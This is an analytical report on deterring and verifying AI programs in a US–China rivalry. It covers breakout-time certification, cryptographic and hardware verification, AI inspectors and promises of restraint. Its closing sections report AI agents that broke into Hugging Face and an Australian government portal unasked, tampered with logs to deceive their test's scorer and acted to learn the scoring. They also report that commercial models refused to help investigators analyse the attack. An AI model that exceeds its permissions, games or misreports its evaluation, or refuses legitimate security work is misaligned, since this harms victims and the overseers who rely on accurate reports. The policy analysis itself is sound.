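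A list of what Yandex could not operate without would have been much more valuable to an attacker than the locations of its six data centers, which satellite images already show. The images don't show how many of the six the company can lose and still operate. Yandex had rehearsed for the loss of one, and Ukraine hit three in four days.

Disclosure can help an attacker even when it reveals no new locations. Suppose a country has 20 large data centers, all visible from space, and losing either of two of them would stop its most advanced project. A rival that can strike four sites, chosen at random, has a 37% chance of hitting at least one of those two. If the country reveals which two are essential, the rival can strike both, and its chance of stopping the project rises to nearly 100%.

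Disclosing locations still matters for the smaller sites, which are much harder to recognize from space. A complete declaration would therefore mostly reveal sites that an attacker might not know about. A rival needs to know about these sites to rule out a hidden project, but they are also the ones that could keep a program going after an attack, so declaring them makes the program easier to sabotage.

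A country with nearly all its chips in a few giant data centers gives away little by declaring the rest. But if a country has spread its chips over hundreds of small sites to survive an attack, a full declaration could undo much of that protection.

### How a truthful report can set the date of an attack

In June 1981, Israel bombed a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad. The reactor's expected start date, which the Israeli government put at early July or early September, gave Israel a deadline. The government said that bombing the reactor after it started operating would have spread radioactive material over the city.

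An AI program's breakout time can do the same. Suppose a state truthfully reports that it could reach the threshold in ten months, and its rival needs three months to organize a response. The rival can wait seven months, and it has good reason to, because it may learn that the program has slowed down, or the two governments may reach an agreement. If the rival had only an estimate of four to sixteen months, a cautious government in its position would have to act within a month.

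If a state is far from the AGI threshold, an accurate report gives it more time and gives its rival more time to discover a mistake. If the state is three months away, an equally accurate report gives the rival reason to act at once. The rival was right to think the program was close, so the report has prevented a mistaken delay rather than a mistaken attack.

A state that foresees this may report its distance from the AGI threshold every quarter while the reports are reassuring and stop when they aren't. But its rival will notice the missing report and assume the worst. A program that stopped reporting only because of a political dispute over secrecy could then look like one about to break out. To avoid this, a state would have to decide at the start what it will do when its reports become alarming. It could slow down before that point, or arrange for an alarming report to lead to talks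 first.

Reports also need far less detail about timing than an attacker would want. A rival deciding whether it can wait needs to know the breakout time in months. It does not need to know when a particular training run will start, when a site will be short of spare equipment or when key staff will all be in one place. Those details would do almost nothing to reduce its fear, but they would help it choose when to attack.

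## Certifying distance without revealing targets

Even a rough estimate of breakout time requires someone to see chip records, training logs and unreleased models, which would be valuable to a saboteur or a thief. A certifier, a third party that reports only an agreed conclusion, can inspect the program in the rival's place.

Barnett and Scher point out that a balance built on threats of sabotage needs AI projects with security strong enough to stop non-state actors from stealing the models, but weak enough for governments to watch each other's progress. A trusted certifier would ease that conflict, because a state could shut out foreign spies and still let its rival know roughly how close its program is to AGI.

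Certification has four steps.

1. The two governments agree on a claim that someone can check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, gives two typical forms: a developer used fewer than X operations to train a model, or the model scores below Y on a particular test.
2. The certifier gets access to the evidence, such as the chips, the training records and the model itself.
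3. It examines the evidence in a protected setting, for instance an isolated computer that releases nothing without both governments' consent.
4. Only the answer comes out. It may be a yes, a no or a broad band such as "more than 12 months".

The RAND researchers stress that someone still has to work out whether a rule like this addresses the real concern. If X is too high, even a truthful yes provides no reassurance.

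### Information barriers and the marble game

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. To confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, they have to measure radiation from it, but a good measurement would reveal the warhead's design. One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement, analyzes it automatically and shows only a green or red light.

The warhead's owner fears that the device secretly stores the data, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show a green light. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, calls the owner's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. Its meaning of certification is narrower than the one used here. A complicated device makes both checks difficult.

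The device can use either of two tests to set the color. It can check for an attribute, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or it can compare the object with a template, a warhead that the inspector already knows to be genuine. Russia, the United States and the IAEA chose attributes for a joint project between 1996 and 2002. But once the parties set the thresholds for the attributes, the owner knows exactly which fakes will pass.

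Glaser and his colleagues wanted to avoid measuring the secret at all. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* gives a simple version.

Suppose Alice has two cups with 37 marbles in each. She wants to convince Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing them. She secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both. He finds 100 in each, the total he expected if she was honest, so he learns that the cups match but not how many marbles they held.

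Suppose the second cup holds only 20. Alice can put 80 marbles in one bucket to hide the shortage, but she doesn't know which bucket Bob will choose for that cup. Half the time he chooses the other one and counts 117 and 83. If she cheats for five rounds, she has a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected, about 3%. Bob can also learn from the wrong totals that the cups differ by 17, so cheating risks revealing part of the secret.

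In the warhead version, a genuine warhead and the object under inspection replace the cups, and neutrons that pass through them replace the marbles. The owner preloads two sets of detectors with a negative image of the warhead, so that if the object matches the warhead, every detector ends with the same count, as if nothing had stood in the beam. In computer simulations in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the test detected the removal of material without revealing the design.

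Two years later, *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reported a test of the approach with real neutrons, using aluminum and steel cubes in place of a warhead. The test could confirm that an arrangement of cubes matched the reference without revealing the arrangement, and could detect significantly different ones. The paper also calculates an owner's chance of cheating undetected. Suppose that, of ten objects, only the reference is genuine, and the owner has prepared the detectors to hide the nine fakes. The inspector assigns the detectors at random, with a one in ten chance of choosing the only pairing that hides the fraud. If the test also misses one wrong pairing in ten, the owner escapes detection 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of the time. More rounds would lower this chance.

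The method needs a genuine warhead for comparison, which inspectors might pick from a deployed missile, but nobody has a reference example of an AI program that is safely far from AGI. A comparison can show that a company is using the same model a certifier tested. A claim about distance is instead an attribute claim, which says that a program falls below some limit. If the limit is 10²⁷ operations, a state can stop just below it and improve the model in ways that the limit doesn't count.

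### Recording training and checking it later

The most developed AI proposals rely on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone with the file can compute its fingerprint, but nobody can feasibly recover the file from its fingerprint or make a different file with the same fingerprint. A data center can therefore give fingerprints of its code, data and results to its rival immediately while keeping the contents secret. If it changes the records later, they will no longer match the fingerprints.

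The Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) describes the next step, in which the operator takes the original records to a neutral data center that both governments have inspected and continue to monitor. Computers there check the fingerprints and test whether the work obeyed the agreed rules, and only the verdict leaves the data center. The rival can keep its tests secret too, because a developer who knew them could prepare a model to pass.

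Inspectors would also rerun a random sample of the recorded work to see whether it gives the recorded results. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. If only one in 100,000 is false, the chance is 3%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a large falsification, such as a disguised training run, but not a small one.

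Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit between a data center and the outside world and fingerprint everything that goes in or out. Optical splitters let the operator see exactly what the inspector receives, so the two sides never have to trust the same processor. This matters because a capable state can hide a flaw in a chip where no inspection is sure to find it. But the device only makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building. It would not detect the secret training of a model that stayed inside, so the designers are working on further taps inside the data center.

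Inspectors can turn checked records into evidence of distance using what MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting. They add up the chip time that the records explain and check whether the remaining time is enough for a forbidden run. The fleet of 600,000 chips in the earlier examples would need 16 months for the threshold run. If its records explain 95% of its chip time, a run using the other 5% would take more than 26 years, or about 2.6 years if algorithms became ten times as efficient.

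AI computations rarely repeat exactly, and a cheat could hide data in the small differences between runs. If doubts remain, Koopmanschap and Barten propose a cruder option, in which the operator switches the chips off and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. Idle chips reveal no code, and a government that wanted to reassure a rival quickly could offer this first.

### Statements signed by chips

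Some chips can produce evidence of what code they ran, using a feature called confidential computing. The chip isolates a computation from everything else on the machine, then uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement identifying the code. Nvidia's recent Hopper and Blackwell chips have this feature.

The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have used this method to show that organizations could inspect a piece of code together and run it on each other's private data without seeing the data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks companies could use the method at scale today, but he would not rely on it for state secrets, because its designers were protecting commercial data and did not expect an attack by the United States or China. A government with the chips in its own buildings could spend years trying to extract a key from them, and if it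 succeeded it could sign false statements.

### Checking sites without publishing addresses

Signed statements could also help protect the addresses of data centers, which a state with many small sites most wants to keep secret. The MIRI researchers describe chips whose rough location can be proved by how quickly they respond to servers in known places. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds of the request is at most about 200 kilometers from the server. This could confirm that a chip is in the declared region without revealing its address, again provided nobody has stolen its key.

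A state could also use fingerprints to hide its list of sites. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a working prototype that uses fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs to track warheads without revealing sensitive operational data. In a simple version for data centers, a country with 200 small sites might give its rival a separate fingerprint for each site's address and chip count. The rival picks 20 at random, and the country reveals only those and opens them to inspection. The rival would learn the locations of only a tenth of the sites, but if 20 of the 200 entries were false, it would have an 89% chance of finding at least one. This check would not detect sites left off the list.

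Harack and colleagues also suggest that inspectors could check a military data center built into shipping containers, which its owner would then move to a secret place. The monitoring equipment would go with it and could reveal its location. If several sensors record the exact time of a loud noise, an analyst can calculate where they are, so the readings would have to stay inside the protected system.

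### AI inspectors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using an AI system to inspect facilities. It would examine code and commands on site and issue either a confidential report or a simple verdict on whether the facility was creating destabilizing new models. The paper considers human inspectors less suitable because they might notice secrets by accident and pass them on. It calls AI inspection speculative but increasingly plausible.

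An AI inspector could read far more code than a human team, and its operators could erase its memory afterward. The inspector could also judge things no simple rule covers, such as whether a project amounts to an intelligence recursion. But the two governments would first have to agree which AI to use. Each would suspect a model built by the other of hidden loyalties, and the inspected developer might have a more capable model that could help it deceive the inspector. MIRI's researchers think this approach depends on favorable developments in AI.

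I expect AI inspectors to be more useful at first for sorting records and picking out suspicious ones, while fixed tests or people make the final decision. For decisions left to people, Harack and colleagues describe a human assessor who would see selected evidence inside the neutral facility and send out a single yes or no for each judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from far outside.

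### What works now and what would take years

| Method | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, whistleblower programs | Now | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Now | They need access to the sites |
| Confidential computing | Now, on the newest chips | A major power could probably break it |
| Network taps | Months for a first device | Nobody has tested them against determined cheating at scale |
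| Secure processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test | Installation would take longer |
| Neutral data center | Construction could start at once | Nobody has published a reliable defense against the strongest attackers |
| New security features inside chips | Several years | A rival cannot fully check a finished chip without destroying it |

The estimates come from the RAND, Oxford and MIRI researchers and from Cankaya and colleagues. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Lifland and his colleagues expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace the best researchers. If they are right, any certificate issued before then would have to rest mainly on interviews, chip counts and idle hardware.

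### What a verdict gives away

A single yes-or-no answer reveals little, but several together can reveal much more. If a certifier told a rival whether a model's score was above any number the rival named, seven questions would be enough to narrow a score between 0 and 100 to within a point. The governments therefore have to set the questions in advance.

A change of band can also reveal more than the band itself. Suppose a certifier reports every three months whether breakout time is above 24 months, between 12 and 24, or below 12. It reports "above 24" in March and "12 to 24" in June. If breakout time has been falling by one month each month, the rival now knows that it is between 21 and 24 months, although the band is a year wide.

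Failing to certify can also raise suspicion. The RAND researchers note that in nuclear inspections, governments may presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has something to hide. Even a late renewal can have this effect. Suppose 5% of harmless programs renew late because of ordinary delays, and 50% of dangerous ones do. A rival that initially sees a 10% chance that a program is dangerous should raise that estimate to about 53% when a renewal is late, far above the 20% trigger belief in the earlier example. States could reduce this danger by renewing early enough that a few weeks' delay leaves no gap between certificates.

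The certifier holds all the information that its verdict leaves out, and that information may leak. American intelligence, for example, penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq. If a rival's spies obtained site plans from the certifier, the plans could make an attack worthwhile even after a reassuring verdict, just as a state's own disclosures can.

A leak of the facility plans alone would be worse than a leak of the whole file, which would also show that the program was harmless and so weaken the motive for attacking. A certifier should keep evidence about the models separate from evidence about the facility, since the people who test models don't need to know how a building gets its power. A neutral data center would be an especially attractive target because it would handle both countries' secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest that each government might keep the right to wipe or destroy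 the center's memory in an emergency.

### When a certificate must expire

The earlier rule that breakout time must exceed the interval between checks plus the response time also limits how long a certificate can last. If *B* is the breakout time when the certifier gathers its evidence and *R* is the rival's response time, the certificate must expire before

*B* − *R*

has passed, counting from the date of the evidence rather than the date of the report.

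Those dates can be far apart. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, or about two and a half months. The table shows how an assessment of that length would affect a rival that needs three months to respond, if each report described the program as it was when the assessment began.

| Breakout time | Certificate must expire within | Next assessment must start within |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 21 months | 18.5 months |
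| 10 months | 7 months | 4.5 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| 5 months | 2 months | No schedule works |

In the last row, a breakout that began just after the evidence date would be half over before even an immediate second assessment could report it. The rival would have two and a half months left but would need three. So slow, thorough inspections can reassure a rival about a program far from the threshold, but one close to it needs continuous monitoring.

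A vague certificate has to expire sooner. If it gives only a range of 12 to 24 months for breakout time, the rival must assume 12, and the certificate lasts less than nine months. Fixed renewal dates avoid revealing the exact breakout time, which anyone who knew the rival's response time could work out if the certifier used it to set each expiry date.

The calculation also depends on how fast a recursion could go. The months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect would be long enough for certificates to be useful. If a recursion took only days or weeks, a program able to start one could not get a useful certificate. Some events, such as a large purchase of chips or a discovery that makes training much cheaper, should cancel a certificate early.

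### Who could certify

An international agency is the familiar choice of certifier. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the nuclear agency's methods one by one for use with AI. An agency can treat many states alike and build up experience, but its multinational staff would give intelligence services more people to recruit. Harack and colleagues think such institutions are most valuable for complicated agreements among three or more states, so an agreement between only the United States and China might not need one.

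A neutral state could host the protected data center. The host could seize the building by force, though Harack and colleagues doubt that hosting would give it much power. With several sites in different countries, no single host could threaten to shut the system down.

The United States and China could also form paired teams, in which specialists from both countries examine the evidence together. Each government would trust its own specialists more than any agency, but the inspected state would most want to keep the other side's specialists out, because they would remember what they saw. Harack and colleagues consider banning assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years afterward. They also consider making assessors live in isolation, but think this would be unworkable in most cases. The two sides' specialists may also disagree. If certification requires both sides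 to agree, either government can raise a false alarm by having its specialists dissent. If one side's approval is enough, the inspected state's own specialists can certify its program over the other side's objections.

Private evaluators already have the technical skill and some of the access. But they work with the companies' consent, and Beijing would probably regard an American evaluator as part of the American side.

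For two rivals with little trust in each other, the most promising arrangement is probably for paired teams to inspect the testing code together and run most of the checks on computers in a neutral country. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar precaution for the recording equipment. Each side could install its own device to fingerprint the same traffic, a neutral party could perhaps add a third, and a mismatch between the fingerprints would alert everyone.

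### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest existing equivalent to a resident certifier is a set of private agreements from late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

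In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Resident evaluators could solve part of the problem of findings expiring, because they might notice a change within days instead of starting a new assessment from nothing. But each month of delay in publication takes a month off a finding's useful life. The comparison with bank examiners also overstates the evaluators' power, because examiners are backed by the state, while a private evaluator depends on an agreement with the company.

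Redaction is the larger obstacle for a foreign government. Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence, saying it could help competitors. That reason is plausible, but a company with something alarming to hide could give the same one.

A redaction should worry a rival more if dangerous programs are more likely than harmless ones to make it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a program is dangerous, and that every dangerous program would withhold a certain piece of evidence but only half of harmless ones would. Seeing that evidence redacted should raise its estimate to about 46%. If all programs withheld that kind of evidence under a rule they had agreed to beforehand, the redaction would not change the estimate. Companies could therefore make their reports more believable by deciding which categories of material to keep secret before anyone knows what the evidence will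 show.

A rival could go further and ask to choose a few of the redacted passages at random, so that a paired team could check in a protected setting whether they supported the published conclusion. Neither company's announced arrangement gives a foreign government this right. The reports also cover only individual companies, so they cannot show what the rest of the country is doing.

METR's willingness to publish an unwelcome finding counts in its favor, because an evaluator that wanted to calm Beijing would not have invented the speed-up at Anthropic. But that makes its alarming reports more believable than its reassuring ones would be. If METR reported next year that an American company was far from the threshold, and the company had again withheld the best evidence, Chinese officials would have good reason to ask for more evidence before relying on the report.

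## Promises to spare programs that stay within limits

A certificate may convince a rival that a program is far from the AGI threshold, but the program's owner gains nothing from it if the rival attacks anyway. In return, the owner needs an assurance of restraint, which is a threatening state's promise not to attack a program that stays within agreed limits.

The threatening state needs this promise too, because its threat won't work without it. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling used the example of the warning "one more step and I shoot", which stops an intruder only if he believes that stopping will keep him safe. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, adds that obeying an unconditional threat may leave the target even more vulnerable, so the threat can provoke the act it was meant to deter.

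### The assurance dilemma

The Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) summarizes an article by the political scientist Reid Pauly on promises to spare a rival that complies, which he calls coercive assurance. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes this from ordinary reassurance, in which a state tries to seem less threatening. A state that gives coercive assurance wants to seem threatening, but only to a rival that disobeys.

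*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's 2025 book on coercion, describes an assurance dilemma. The steps a state takes to make its threat believable can make its promise to spare a compliant rival less believable. MAIM has this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, and advise states to expand their ability to launch cyberattacks on AI projects. A rival that sees these preparations will believe the threat, but it may also conclude that it will be attacked whatever it does.

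In the example from the start of this report, a successful bid for superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and its ordinary AI program is worth 30. The state holds back only if restraint is worth more to it than racing.

| Chance that sabotage defeats a bid | Average value of racing | Restraint pays if the chance of being attacked anyway is below |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 33% |
| 90% | 10 | 67% |
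| 95% | 5 | 83% |

A stronger threat makes the state willing to accept a weaker promise, which fits Pauly's finding that targets take bigger risks to avoid worse punishments. But a stronger threat can backfire if it also makes an attack on a restrained program more likely. Suppose a rival's preparations raise the chance of defeating a bid from 80% to 90%, and the chance that it attacks a restrained program from 10% to 70%. The value of racing falls from 20 to 10, but the value of restraint falls from 27 to 9, so the state switches from restraint to racing.

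Pauly cites estimates that American threats have worked only 18% to 31% of the time, depending on how one counts. He also finds that US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances. These figures don't prove that a lack of assurances caused the failures, since governments often use threats to back demands the target would find very hard to accept. His case studies of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran are better evidence, because they draw on records of what leaders expected to happen if they complied.

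He gives three reasons why a state that complies may suffer anyway, and a remedy for each. All three apply to AI.

| Reason | How it could arise with AI | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The threatening state has several demands | China limits its training runs, but Washington keeps up the pressure over Taiwan | Tie each threat to one demand |
| Someone else can carry out the punishment | A third state sabotages the program | Restrain, compensate or exclude the third state |
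| Complying reveals something new | A full chip count exposes smuggled chips | Tell the target beforehand what you already know |

In the 1990s, Iraq admitted only as much about its weapons as it thought its enemies already knew. When Saddam Hussein concluded that compliance would never end the sanctions, he told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or without them. China would face a similar choice over its smuggled chips. The United States could make an honest declaration safer by sharing its own estimate first and promising not to punish China for chips it declared by a certain date.

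A government may also be unable to stop an attack it no longer wants. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, describes the German threat to bomb Rotterdam in 1940. The city was surrendering, but the order to hold off reached the air base late, and the bombers dropped 60 tons of explosives on the city. A state that prepares sabotage in advance so that it can respond quickly needs an equally quick way to call it off.

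### What the promise has to specify

An assurance of restraint has five parts:

- **Who is spared:** the whole country's AI program, or only certain companies or sites.
- **For what conduct:** the limits the program must keep, such as a number of chips or a ban on recursion.
- **From which acts:** missile strikes only, or also cyberattacks, covert interference and spying.
- **For how long:** a fixed term, or until either side gives notice.
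- **On whose judgment:** who decides whether the program has crossed a limit, and whether an attack has broken the promise.

The MAIM proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues supplies part of such a promise. It separates destabilizing AI projects, which states may sabotage, from acceptable uses such as consumer services. Inspections would help states spare harmless data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show they were not hiding missile deployments.

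Such a promise leaves open who judges whether a program has stayed within limits. According to the same paper, a state can expect to lose its project if *any* rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. So a program could pass one government's inspection, and another government that had never agreed to the inspection or accepted its result could still attack it.

Mazarr proposes what he calls a mirror image of MAIM. The United States and China would formally commit not to preempt (in this report's terms, preventively attack) each other's AI progress. Washington could make this official doctrine and be open about its military posture. It could also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that China does not think the United States means to subjugate it. He doesn't expect promises alone to solve the problem, because the two countries trust each other too little. He sees them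 as a base for further measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.

An unconditional pledge not to sabotage a rival's program would protect that program whatever it did, so nobody would have to decide whether it had crossed a limit. This would remove the assurance dilemma by giving up the threat of sabotage. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually, a state gives up little by making the pledge. But a government that saw recursive self-improvement under way in a rival's program, and expected it to bring lasting domination, would have a strong motive to break its word. The pledge is therefore more believable while both programs are far from the AGI threshold.

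States could also make their pledges reciprocal, so that an attack by one would free the other to respond, or put them in a treaty. The UN Charter already forbids most uses of force against another state, so a treaty would be more useful for covert interference, whose legal status is less clear. The parties could specify that corrupting a training run counts as a breach even if it causes no deaths or physical damage.

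### Libya and Iran

In December 2003, Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programs. According to *When Do Threats Work?*, the American invasion of Iraq that March, which many people credited for the agreement, had a mixed effect. It made Qaddafi more interested in a deal but also more afraid that the United States would disarm him and attack anyway. Each increase in the threat led him to ask for more assurance. American and British negotiators excluded people who might derail the talks. They also showed him intelligence they had gathered by infiltrating the black-market network that had supplied Libya, so he knew that a confession would tell them little they didn't already know.

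In 2011, American and British airpower helped overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Pauly considers this a breach of the 2003 assurance. In 2018, after John Bolton, the US national security adviser, held up Libya as a model for North Korea, North Korean state media replied that the United States had coaxed Libya to "disarm itself and then swallowed it up by force".

Libya shows that an assurance can help close a deal and still fail to protect the state that accepted it, though it doesn't show that disarming caused the attack. The Western powers intervened in a civil war with UN authority to protect civilians, a situation that a promise about weapons programs did not clearly cover. An AI pledge could have the same gap if, for example, a war began over Taiwan and data centers became ordinary military targets.

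The 2015 Iran deal came only four years after Qaddafi's death, so his fate did not rule out all such bargains. The Obama administration separated its nuclear demands from its complaints about Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and limited the ways Congress could block sanctions relief. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* adds that Israel had by then decided against striking alone.

In 2018 the Trump administration reimposed sanctions on Iran, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal's limits. So compliance did not protect Iran when the American president changed. The case is weaker evidence about promises not to attack, because the broken promise concerned sanctions. Pauly expects promises of sanctions relief to be harder to make believable, because a government has to act to lift sanctions but can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing.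 Still, the later American strikes on Iran show that governments can't be relied on to hold back from attacking either.

### The India–Pakistan agreement

India and Pakistan have kept a promise of this sort for more than three decades. On 31 December 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The agreement addressed a real worry about preventive attack, because Pakistan had feared earlier in the decade that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta.

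The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) bars each country from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in" an attack on the other's nuclear facilities, directly or indirectly. According to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, the agreement covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores holding significant quantities of radioactive material. Each January the two governments exchange the latitude and longitude of every installation, but not detailed accounts of what happens inside.

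The agreement entered into force on 27 January 1991, and the two countries began exchanging lists of nuclear installations a year later, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026). News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) counts the exchange of 1 January 2026 as the 35th in a row. The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations* reported that the promise survived the fighting of 7 to 10 May 2025. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, a study based on declassified documents and interviews, finds that both countries have complied in peace and in conflict.

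| Part of the promise | MAIM's distinction | Mazarr's pledge | India–Pakistan agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is spared | Acceptable AI projects | The other country's AI development | Nuclear installations |
| For what conduct | Staying out of destabilizing projects | Any | Any |
| From which acts | Sabotage | Preventive attack; covert interference needs spelling out | Any action aimed at destruction or damage |
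| For how long | Open | Open | No end date; new lists every year |
| On whose judgment | Each rival's own | Open | No body rules on breaches |

The agreement between India and Pakistan has no inspections or compliance measures, and each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete. It works anyway because it protects the listed sites regardless of what their owners do there. India doesn't need to know what a listed Pakistani enrichment plant is producing to know that the plant is off limits. Each country also has some reason to list its sites honestly, because a site it leaves out may not be protected.

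But perhaps neither country wanted to break the promise anyway. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and since then an attack could have led to nuclear retaliation, with or without an agreement. Bombing a reactor might also spread radioactive material across the border. The record therefore shows that enemies can exchange the locations of sensitive sites without disaster, but it doesn't show how much the promise restrained them.

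Simply copying the arrangement between India and Pakistan would not work for AI either. A list of protected data centers would also protect one that was running an intelligence recursion, and a frightened rival would be unlikely to accept that. The two AI rivals could instead protect only listed sites that pass inspection, but their promise would then depend on the inspectors' judgment. India and Pakistan have avoided that dependence.

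### Failures that look like sabotage

An attack on a training run may be less obvious than an attack on a reactor. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without software faults, which makes covert interference harder to detect. According to the 2025 RAND collection, a state cannot credibly threaten to punish attacks that it cannot trace. A promise not to attack is also less credible when violations cannot be traced, and accidents that look like attacks can undermine it even if it is kept.

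Suppose one large training run in ten fails for ordinary reasons, and sabotage would make six in ten fail. A developer's government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is interfering. If the run fails, that estimate should rise to 24%, so the rival is still probably innocent. But if the initial estimate had been 20%, perhaps during a crisis, the same failure would raise it to 60%, and the government might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

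A successful training run doesn't prove that the rival kept its promise. Interference could make a model slightly worse without causing an obvious failure. The developer might blame its own methods, and the rival could keep benefiting from the agreement it was breaking.

### Intrusions that no government ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The case is relevant because neither company knew at first who was responsible.

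The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly attributed the intrusion to autonomous agents, but the company did not know which model they used. The company had a record of more than 17,000 events. Commercial AI models refused to help analyze the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines.

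Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the rest of the timeline. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents the next day, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July. The agents had tampered with logs of their actions to deceive the system that scored their test. Hugging Face could therefore identify the type of attacker within days, but it learned who was behind the attack only because OpenAI investigated itself and admitted responsibility.

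In the second case, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health statistics portal, where it reached aggregate data but no personal information. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the intrusion to 18 July, while The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* puts it in June. Australian agencies did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI told them on 10 September by emailing a department's general address, and officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing almost two weeks later. Ministers accepted that nobody had asked the agent to break in.

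News of the Australian incident broke during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert argued that the incident raised, for the first time, the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts without a political decision. The Hugging Face attack had already raised that prospect, though its target was a company. The Australian incident added a diplomatic problem, but Australia was easy to reassure because it is an American ally.

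If the agent had entered a Chinese AI laboratory while a pledge against sabotage was in force, Beijing would have had good reason to suspect the US government. The US could truthfully have denied responsibility, but a guilty government would have denied it too. Even the officials issuing the denial might not have known for weeks whether it was true.

The wording of the India–Pakistan agreement would not settle such a case, because no state undertook or encouraged the intrusion. An AI pledge would need a separate duty to control companies' agents, report intrusions quickly and help repair the damage. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September could carry those reports. A state that did not report an accident would then be breaking the pledge, even though the accident itself was not a breach.

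### Attacks by third states

A promise between Washington and Beijing would not bind other governments. If three other states each had an independent 10% chance of attacking a restrained program in a given year, the program would face a 27% chance of at least one attack. With four such states the chance would be 34%, which is just enough to make racing the better choice in the first row of the earlier table, even if the main rival keeps its promise.

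The main rival can reduce this danger by refusing to help third states carry out sabotage. A pledge that borrowed the words "encouraging" and "indirectly" from the India–Pakistan agreement would also rule out passing targets or tools to a friendly state. A great power could also promise to oppose an attack by its partners, though it cannot promise to control them. A third state might even want its sabotage to look like the work of the power that made the pledge.

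### What could make restraint credible

A joint investigation would help an innocent state defend itself against suspicion of sabotage. In the earlier example, a failed run raised that suspicion to 24%. Suppose investigators can find an innocent cause for 80% of ordinary failures, and would wrongly find one for 20% of sabotaged runs. If they find such a cause, suspicion falls to about 7%. If they don't, it rises to 56%. The two states would therefore also have to agree beforehand on what happens after an inconclusive result.

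The Hugging Face case is a small precedent. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI had pledged to support a joint investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the agents' behavior. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and found that the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

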